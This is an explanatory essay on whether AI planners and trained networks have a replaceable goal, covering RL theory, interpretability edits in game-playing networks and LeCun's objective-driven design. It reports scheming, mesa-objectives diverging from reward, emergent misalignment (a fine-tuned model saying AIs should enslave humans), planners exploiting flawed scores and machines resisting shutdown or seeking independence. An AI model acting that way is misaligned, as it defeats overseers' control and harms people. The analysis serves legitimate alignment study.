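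Few users need a planner that accepts every goal. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot arm that has to perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one. A case like this requires much less exploration. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) considers rewards from a class fixed before exploration starts, whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The main term in the amount of exploration required is then SAH³/ε², the same order as for one reward. A second term, S²AH⁴/ε, matters less as the required accuracy rises.

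*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N rewards that needs an amount of data growing only with the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand rewards to a million doubles that logarithmic factor. Covering every possible reward unavoidably takes much more data. Ridel and Cohen proved a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε² for worlds whose dynamics can change from step to step, which matches the best known algorithms apart from logarithmic terms.

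These results also assume that learning about one state teaches the agent nothing about another. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to learn about each one separately, so its world model has to generalise. If the world has enough structure, the need for extra data can disappear. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows this for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear functions of a known list of features. So the factor of S isn't an estimate of how much extra data a real robot would need for a replaceable goal.

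### The price in computation

Even with a perfect world model, a planner has to work out a plan for each new goal. In a small world, it can do this by computing the best action in every state, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and the length of the horizon. This is impossible in a large world because there are too many states to list.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to plan whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner uses a simulator to try each of k actions C times from the current state, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to depth H. It assigns a value of zero to the states at depth H. It then works back up, averaging over the C samples of each action and taking the best action at each state.

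This method comes close to allowing a fully replaceable goal. It accepts any bounded reward, uses no learned value function or policy, and guarantees near-optimal behaviour, but its running time grows as (kC)^H.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner has to look 22 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth at most a tenth of the largest possible return. If it samples each of two actions three times at every step, the bottom of the tree has 6²², or about 10¹⁷, simulated states. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to look 230 steps ahead. Even if nothing is random and one sample per action is enough, two actions give about 10⁶⁹ paths.

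Kearns and colleagues proved that no planner relying only on a simulator can always avoid exponential growth in the number of simulator calls. Suppose a tree has two branches at every node, a depth of H, and a single reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The simulator returns zero everywhere else, so the planner can't tell which branch leads to the reward and needs on the order of 2^H calls to find it.

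A value function removes the difficulty. Kearns and colleagues note that a planner can replace the zeros at the bottom with an estimate of what would follow. In the hidden-reward tree, an accurate estimate identifies the correct branch at every node, so the planner needs to look only one step ahead. But this is also a very simple case of Millidge's trade-off. The estimate works because it encodes where the reward is, so if the reward moves to another leaf, the estimate becomes useless and the planner must do the full search again.

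### A chain of misleading rewards

Monte Carlo tree search saves computation by spending most of its simulations on branches that have done well so far. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree on which this strategy performs very badly.

At each step of a chain, the planner can leave or continue. In a chain of four steps, leaving at once earns 0.75, and leaving after one, two or three steps earns 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Continuing all four times earns 1. The best plan is to continue every time, but each further step seems to make things worse until the search reaches the end.

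Suppose a program uses AlphaZero's selection rule with c = 1.25, equal priors, no value network, and simulations that run until they reach an ending. Ties go to leaving. The search first continues on simulation 4, leaves at the next step and receives 0.5. After 125 simulations it has left at once 108 times and continued 17 times, for an average of only 0.43. On simulation 126 it finally reaches the 1. A complete tree of this depth has just 16 paths, so checking them all would have been much quicker. The gap widens as the chain grows:

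| Steps in the chain | Simulations before the search finds the best ending | Paths in a complete tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 126 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,088 | 32 |
| 6 | 10,440 | 64 |

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the selection rule that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use. For 20 steps and a somewhat larger exploration constant, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. A complete tree of that depth has about a million paths. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸ for this example, but that figure follows only if natural logarithms replace the base-2 logarithms in the formula.)

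The result depends on the search having no learned guidance and revisiting endings it has already seen. A program that skipped fully explored branches would avoid this particular problem. Coquelin and Munos also propose safer search rules, including one that explores more near the root. That rule has a guaranteed limit on its losses, but it tries both first moves almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, even if every ending on one side of the tree is worth zero and every ending on the other is worth one.

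Fast search assumes that early rewards are a fair guide to later ones. In the same world, that assumption can hold for one goal but not for another.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorems add little

Millidge also presents his trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on the rest. By a related theorem, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of labelling examples "yes" or "no". This is because the labels seen so far carry no information about the others if all labellings are equally likely.

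Real problems are not drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that almost all uniformly drawn data are patternless. The probability that a random string can be compressed by at least 100 bits is below one in 10²⁹, yet real datasets compress very well.

They also found that different kinds of data share structure. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, and the researchers could prove that part of the networks' accuracy would carry over to new examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that some algorithms have an overall advantage if simpler problems are more likely. However, the algorithms it proves to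 work well on all structured problems are computable only in the limit.

Another reason the theorems fit Millidge's case poorly is that they average over unrelated problems, whereas a planner given a new goal still faces the same world dynamics. A uniformly random goal would also give every state an unrelated score. In a large world nobody could write such a goal down, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it. The hidden-reward tree and the misleading chain are better evidence for a trade-off because they show how particular goals make planning hard, but they don't show how often people choose such goals.

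### Guidance computed from a written goal

The lower bound of Kearns and colleagues applies to planners that can only query a simulator, not to those that can read a description of the world and the goal. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes HSP, a program that derives its own guidance from a problem written in a standard language called Strips. A Strips problem lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that should be true at the end, and the actions. Each action has conditions it requires, facts it makes true and facts it makes false.

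To estimate how far a state is from the goal, HSP solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. Suppose a truck is at A and has to fetch a parcel from B. The real plan has four actions: drive to B, load, drive back and unload. In the easier version, the truck still counts as being at A after it drives to B, so it can load the parcel and unload it at A without driving back, and the estimate is three actions. HSP uses these estimates to choose which states to explore first, much as AlphaZero uses its value network.

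If the goal changes, HSP computes new estimates from the new description, with no training. This weakens Millidge's argument, because good guidance does not have to be learned and stored for one goal. HSP was also competitive with the best planners of other kinds at a 1998 planning contest.

However, the easier version can leave out what makes a problem hard. For example, driving may use fuel in the original problem, but the truck in the easier version still has a full tank after every trip. The method also requires someone to write down the facts and actions, and a neural network that predicts images contains no such list.

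A learned system can also do some of the preparation by storing predictions of how often each of many policies will visit each state. Given a new reward, it multiplies each state's predicted visits by its reward, adds up the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the highest total. *TD-JEPA* (2025) proves that this yields an optimal policy for any reward function, provided the stored predictions are perfect and the policies are already optimal for a broad family of rewards.

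Real systems can represent a new reward only approximately. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on the resulting loss. The limit depends on how badly the system reconstructs the reward and on how far the policy it picks differs from the best policy in the states it visits. If either error is zero, there is no loss. A crude version of a goal can therefore be good enough if it leads to the same behaviour.

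### What a general agent already contains

The amount of data required may matter less for an agent that is already good at many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an accurate model of the environment can be derived from such an agent's choices, whether or not anyone built a model into it.

The agent in the theorem takes a goal as input and chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that if the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability p, the agent achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)p. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who can query the agent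 can then compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent must observe the state fully and choose its actions without randomness, and the goal depth n must be greater than 1. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.024 at depth 1,001.

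The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a stiff door opens it. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action a and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or start with action b and then have it open more than k times in 100 pushes. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative, so its first action shows which one that is. If it prefers b for small k and switches to a at about k = 30, the door opens on roughly 30 per cent of pushes.

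The policy of an agent that passes this test already contains the kind of information that reward-free exploration collects. In principle, a developer could extract the model from the policy and plan for a new goal without gathering more data. This weakens part of Millidge's argument, because a system that is competent at enough goals must keep information that is useful for other goals.

Planning with the extracted model can still take exponential time. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The model can also be inaccurate on rare events. If the true probability P is 0.001, the estimate extracted from the same agent at depth 101 could be off by up to 0.0047, nearly five times P. Planning for a new goal that depends on such an event might fail badly.

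The result also doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal and still provide no information about the transition probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The models extracted from these agents still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

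Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe the state. Cifuentes also showed that for agents that don't choose at random, much simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences, are enough.

The extension to hidden states is odd because it applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so moving at random is as good as any other way of completing them. The agent only has to judge which bet has better odds, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, the agent may not need a model of the environment at all.

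*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent may need high accuracy only for the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. This reduces how much the agent must model accurately, but those transitions can differ from one goal to the next. The *AnyGoal* benchmark (2026) tests whether world models can predict what happens under new goals that combine familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. This was still difficult for a diverse set of current models.

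*AnyGoal* calls it "neither realistic nor necessary" to train a model on every combination. A model that has learned how pushing moves a block, for example, shouldn't need examples of every block being pushed in every room. It does need enough data on each local mechanism like this one, and a training method that separates the effect of an action from the habits of whoever collected the data.

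## The case that trained networks have no separate goal to replace

Another reason to doubt that a capable system will have a replaceable goal applies to neural networks that learn to act without a built-in planner, because nobody builds a separate place for a goal into them. Such a network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together until the network's actions earn a high reward. The reward function is part of the training program, and the finished network runs without it.

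*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that we have no good reason to expect a goal slot to form in a network's weights. The essay is about scheming, the worry that an AI could behave well in training to pursue other goals later. According to the researcher Joe Carlsmith, some analyses of scheming assume that an AI has a goal slot and a separate "goal-achieving engine" that would immediately start pursuing any new goal.

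Belrose and Pope first object that networks generally work better when developers train them end to end for one task instead of assembling them from separately trained, reusable modules. Millidge's argument about compute suggests why. Belrose and Pope also object that a goal describes a system's behaviour rather than being a component of the system. On this view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many rules of thumb, each active in certain situations, and people may then summarise the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

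Belrose and Pope discuss a frog that snaps at flies. In its normal surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that targets dots eats as well as one that targets flies. They think there is no precise further fact about whether the frog is after flies or dots.

The engineering objection is weaker than it looks because it concerns how to train a network, not what training produces. In the essay's discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that evolution shaped animals end to end, yet they became very modular. The reply was that modularity is too vague a concept to be useful. Another commenter defended talk of goals with a chess example. Suppose a program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. We can't predict from a list of its past behaviour what it will do when that promotion wins the game, but we can from the description "it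 is trying to win". The example shows that goals can be useful for prediction, but not that the program stores its goal in one place.

### An inner objective that doesn't describe the behaviour

Belrose and Pope also argue that finding an objective inside a system wouldn't settle what the system does. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

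This program has a search and an explicit objective, but its choices depend heavily on what the language model proposes. With N = 1, the classifier has no influence. With N = 1,000, a plan that the language model writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing among the candidates.

As N grows, Belrose and Pope expect the program to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to discover blackmail, because nothing in ordinary hospital plans would train the classifier to give blackmail an extreme score. That is plausible for this classifier but less convincing for an objective that scores outcomes correctly, such as the result of a chess game. Their own example also shows that a system can have a goal slot. If the hospital replaced the classifier with one that estimates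 cost, the program would choose cheaper plans from those the language model generates.

### Why training might favour a general search

A general-purpose search is a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth thinks one could appear in a network because training tends to find compact solutions, which he also thinks is why networks generalise at all. If a solution needs only some of the weights, the rest can take almost any value, so many more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them. A network that faces many kinds of problem could store a separate skill for each, but one search procedure for all of them would take less space.

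Search also breaks problems into smaller ones. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first plan the drive to Sacramento. If the same procedure plans both drives, it has to accept different destinations. On this argument, a replaceable target is useful even to a system that always has the same final goal.

Wentworth admitted that researchers don't yet understand search or the biases of training well enough to make this argument formal. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search saves space in current network designs. The essay's side replied that much talk of internal search is incoherent, and that networks are biased either against search or towards harmless forms of it.

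If the compression argument is right, replaceable targets should appear in networks that have to solve varied problems. The networks researchers have examined most closely for planning are a poor test of this, because each learned a single game.

### What a learned optimiser is

Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

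Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Likewise, training searches for weights that earn a high reward, and the resulting network may or may not search for anything itself. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and the objective it uses the mesa-objective.

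The mesa-objective can differ from the reward. Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. A network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things do equally well in training, but they go to different places in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is roughly the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Goal reductionists accept behavioural objectives, but a goal slot would have to hold a mesa-objective. The definition of an optimiser requires an explicit objective, but this doesn't guarantee a slot, because the search might work only with that objective.

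### The proposal to redirect the search

If a network does contain a search with a replaceable target, researchers might be able to set that target themselves. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes identifying the network's internal concept for what researchers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then locating the search process and rewiring it to target that concept. The mesa-objective would then match the chosen objective, because researchers would have set it directly.

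The plan assumes that the network's concepts match ones that people recognise, and that its search can be given new targets. Wentworth adds that someone still has to choose a good target, and that researchers would probably have to reset it repeatedly during training. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Commenters doubted that a network would stay skilled if its search were redirected to a new goal. A network can compare only a tiny share of all possible plans, so planning well depends mostly on producing good candidates. One commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, its specialised knowledge about winning would no longer guide it well, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

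Wentworth replied that a system can compute guidance for each new goal, as the planner HSP does, and that some guidance depends more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with any route on a map. He also said that researchers should change only the outermost target, because the search must keep setting its own targets for subproblems. One critic agreed that this could work in a network built that way but still expected trained networks to be more specialised.

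### A maze network with a partly movable target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that takes an image of a maze and outputs a move. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese that always lay in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances in the maze. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4 per cent accurate.

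A network's activations are the numbers it computes from an image. About halfway through this network, they form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 activations each. In 11 of the channels, high values track the location of the cheese. The researchers set one of these 32,768 activations to a high value at a place they chose. The network often went towards that place and ignored the real cheese.

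To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probability, per step, that the network would follow the direct route to a chosen square. Across all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move is about 1.3 per cent, and at 0.695 it is about 2.6 per cent. The network may still arrive more often than that, since it can correct a wrong move. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

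Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored a single number for how much each destination is worth, we would expect both adding and subtracting to work.

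The channels seem closer to a marker of the cheese's location than to an objective. Moving the marker changes the destination but doesn't give the network a different kind of task, such as visiting every dead end. The study also didn't identify a search procedure that uses the marker, so it can't show that the goal is separate from the search.

Even the claim that the network has the goal of reaching cheese is open to dispute. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for some may be indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. This is a good reason to be careful about inferring a goal from a few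 activations. The difficulty matters less when testing whether a goal can be replaced, because researchers can choose a destination, make the edit and count how often the network gets there.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, provide better evidence of search. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network designed to play such games without a built-in world model or search procedure. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move.

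In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that such a network forms plans. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, the predictions trace routes from boxes to targets, which improve as the network gets more time to compute.

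To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to start the agent or box along the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network solved the level by the long route in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases for the agent's path and 56.2 to 80.6 per cent for a box's. Edits based on random probes succeeded in at most 34 per cent. The successful edits changed the network's plan but not its goal, since it still put every box on a target.

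Other researchers tried to edit information closer to the goal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested probes for which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) edited individual channels without probes. The table counts an edit as a success if at least one of the alternatives tried had the intended effect.

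| What the edit changes | Study | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next move | 2025 | 99.7% |
| The route of a box, through channels | 2025 | 86.3% |
| The route of a box, through a probe | 2024 | 82.5% |
| Which box comes next | 2024 | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 2024 | 13.2% |

Edits to the choice of target rarely work, although edits close to the action almost always do. This may be partly because the target probe was less accurate. But the 2024 study found that when the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so whatever makes it select good solutions was still in place.

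The 2025 study worked out much of how the plan forms. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Certain weights extend each route a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can replace it. If two routes for a box compete, the one with stronger values suppresses the other. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

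In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans. The later study describes competition between routes and calls the network a mesa-optimiser. Its findings count against the idea that end-to-end training produces only rules of thumb.

However, the network's goal is only partly separate from its search. The values in the route channels work somewhat like a score, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. Training also penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of this penalty in the route values. The network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and it usually follows the first route to connect. A developer who wanted to remove this tendency would find no step penalty to set to zero, so they would have to change how the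 search runs.

The network's planning ability was easier to change. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. Separate channels mark the targets, so researchers may be able to move a target as Mini and colleagues moved the cheese. The network would still push boxes onto targets by short routes.

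### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Several studies examine the network that proposes its moves without its tree search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes this network as a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which lets researchers trace where it holds information.

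In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used activation patching. They ran the network on a tactical puzzle and on an altered version of the position, then copied the activations for one square from one run into the other. This had an unusually large effect on the network's current move when the square was one where a piece would land later in the best line. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The 2025 study found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

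Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move gains support in the network's middle layers but is not the final answer. It concluded that learned priors override look-ahead in these positions, rather than that look-ahead fails. In the hospital program, the part that evaluates plans similarly shares control with learned habits.

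These experiments measure which information affects a move. They don't redirect the network to a new goal, so there is no success rate to compare with the maze edits. The researchers also looked for future moves, not for a representation of winning. The network may not represent winning at all, because it could learn which moves to look ahead to without representing why those moves are good.

### Goals in prompts and dispositions in weights

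Unlike these game-playing networks, language models accept goals in words. In an early test, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues gave a kitchen robot 101 instructions, such as to deal with a spilled drink. A language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and separate value functions estimated how likely each skill was to succeed. In a mock kitchen, the system chose a suitable sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time and carried it out successfully 74 per cent of the time.

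A user could change the robot's goal just by writing a new sentence, so the prompt served as a partial goal slot. It was only partial because the model has to interpret the words and keeps whatever tendencies training gave it, including a tendency to refuse some requests.

Those tendencies don't seem to be separate from one another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant adds security flaws without telling the user. They asked the model eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such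 as a security class.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, found internal features that strongly influence this behaviour, including one associated with toxic characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. Developers can therefore shift such a disposition with little further training, but that disposition affects many behaviours at once.

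## The case for a replaceable goal as a safety feature

Fine-tuning can change many of a language model's behaviours at once, as the experiment with insecure code showed. Yann LeCun thinks developers should avoid this problem by building machines in which people specify the goal separately and a planner works out how to meet it. Engineers would deliberately build in the goal slot that Belrose and Pope doubt will form in a network by itself. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to pursue the idea at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

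### The parts of LeCun's design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the world model makes predictions from that estimate. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The actor searches for a sequence of actions with low total energy. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

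The cost module has a fixed part and a trained part. Developers write the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change it, because the machine's behaviour could otherwise drift. The trained part, the critic, is a value function with the sign reversed. It learns from pairs in memory, each made up of a past state and the intrinsic cost that followed some time afterwards. The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

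C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s) + v₁·TC₁(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

Each IC is a fixed drive, such as avoiding extreme heat or keeping the battery charged, and each TC is a trained critic. The configurator chooses the weights u and v, so the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times.

The machine chooses actions by model predictive control. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and improve one sequence of actions step by step instead of sampling many. LeCun calls this Mode 2. It is slow, and the machine has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. To save effort, the machine can train a policy to imitate the planner's choices and later act directly from that policy, which LeCun calls Mode 1.

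In his lectures, LeCun separates the task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms that keep the machine safe (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). The task objective can change with every job. The guardrails score every state along the predicted path and apply at every level of a plan. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level reduces the distance to Paris and sets a subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below then plans to go down to the street and take a taxi.

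### Why he expects the machine to be controllable

LeCun wants AI systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He argues for this partly by criticising language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent, this probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent for 500. Fine-tuning can lower e, but long answers would still go wrong.

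The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, which looks wrong. In his slides for a 2026 lecture, LeCun himself credits AI with winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a proof needs many correct steps in a row (LeCun, 2026, *World Models*).

His positive argument is better. In the 2022 paper, he compares four ways to specify behaviour: program it directly, write an objective, have the machine imitate an expert, or have it infer an objective from the expert's actions. An objective is easier to write than a complete behaviour, and it still applies when circumstances change, because the machine can look for another way to satisfy it. The same is true of safety. Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond well in situations that resemble its training examples, while a planner with guardrails scores the predicted consequences of each plan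 it considers, even in situations that nobody anticipated.

This protection depends on whether the guardrails are penalties weighed against the task or hard limits. Suppose a warehouse robot minimises a penalty of 1 point per second, plus 5 points for passing within a metre of a worker. A 20-second shortcut past the worker totals 25 points and a 28-second route that keeps its distance totals 28, so the robot takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty for passing too close to 10 points makes the robot take the longer route, but if that route took more than 30 seconds, the robot would choose the shortcut again. A hard limit would exclude the shortcut however much time it saved, though it could leave the robot with no permitted route. LeCun's descriptions allow both readings. In 2024 he described a machine that minimises the task and guardrail objectives together, and in 2026 one that accomplishes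 a task "subject to safety guardrails".

The 2022 design has two other gaps. First, the configurator sets the weights of the intrinsic costs as well as those of the critics, so it could give a weight of zero even to a guardrail that nobody can rewrite. Developers would have to prevent it from changing the guardrail weights. Second, in Mode 1 the machine acts without using the world model or the cost module. A policy that imitates a safe planner will usually act safely in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one nothing checks its actions against the guardrails. LeCun criticises fine-tuned models for the same weakness.

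The critic also limits how freely people can replace the goal, because its predictions become outdated when the task changes, like those of the old value function in the example with two moves. A separate critic for each drive would help, since the configurator could reweight them, but each would still predict costs based on the machine's earlier behaviour.

### Byrnes's critique of the fixed cost

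All this assumes that someone can write the right objective. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable machines. But he objects that LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on what the intrinsic cost should contain, and that following them would probably produce a machine that doesn't care about people.

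Some of the drives that LeCun suggests make a machine harder to control. If a machine has a hunger drive to keep its battery charged and people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to make itself independent of them. Pain and curiosity raise similar problems. Developers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a capable machine may need curiosity to learn at all. He also argues that almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives a machine some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

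LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes works out how a developer might build one into a robot. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether a nearby person feels joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The developer then freezes the network and makes it part of the intrinsic cost.

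A machine could score very well on this measure by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thank it. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect that it wouldn't. He doesn't claim that this outcome is certain, since a planner can fail to find a high-scoring plan or have other objectives that count against it.

He identifies two places where a learned score can fail. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict the scores of plans unlike any the machine has tried. Both are problems of out-of-distribution generalisation, and the machine's planning makes them worse. If odd textures in a film raise the happiness score, a planner that can edit films may find those textures and play the result on a loop. A machine that can invent new technology has a huge range of plans to consider, and will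 likewise favour any that the critic wrongly scores well.

The critique is strongest for machines with a wide choice of plans. A warehouse robot that can only choose a route has few ways to exploit a faulty score. Byrnes also admits that his version of the social drive is a guess at what LeCun meant, and a developer could train a better one. But LeCun presents the architecture as a route to machines that match or exceed human intelligence, which would have a very wide choice of plans.

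Byrnes still finds the separation useful because it lets him assume that the world model and the critic are different data structures, and that developers know where each one is and how it learns. He suggests that if developers could understand a trained critic well enough, they could shape the machine's motivation directly without a perfect intrinsic cost. One commenter warned against trusting the labels, because planning and evaluation can also occur in components labeled for other purposes.

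### How search finds the errors in an objective

The mechanism behind Byrnes's second worry appears whenever someone picks the best of many options using imperfect scores, even if the machine has no bad intentions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high, so whoever chooses it should expect it to turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are right on average.

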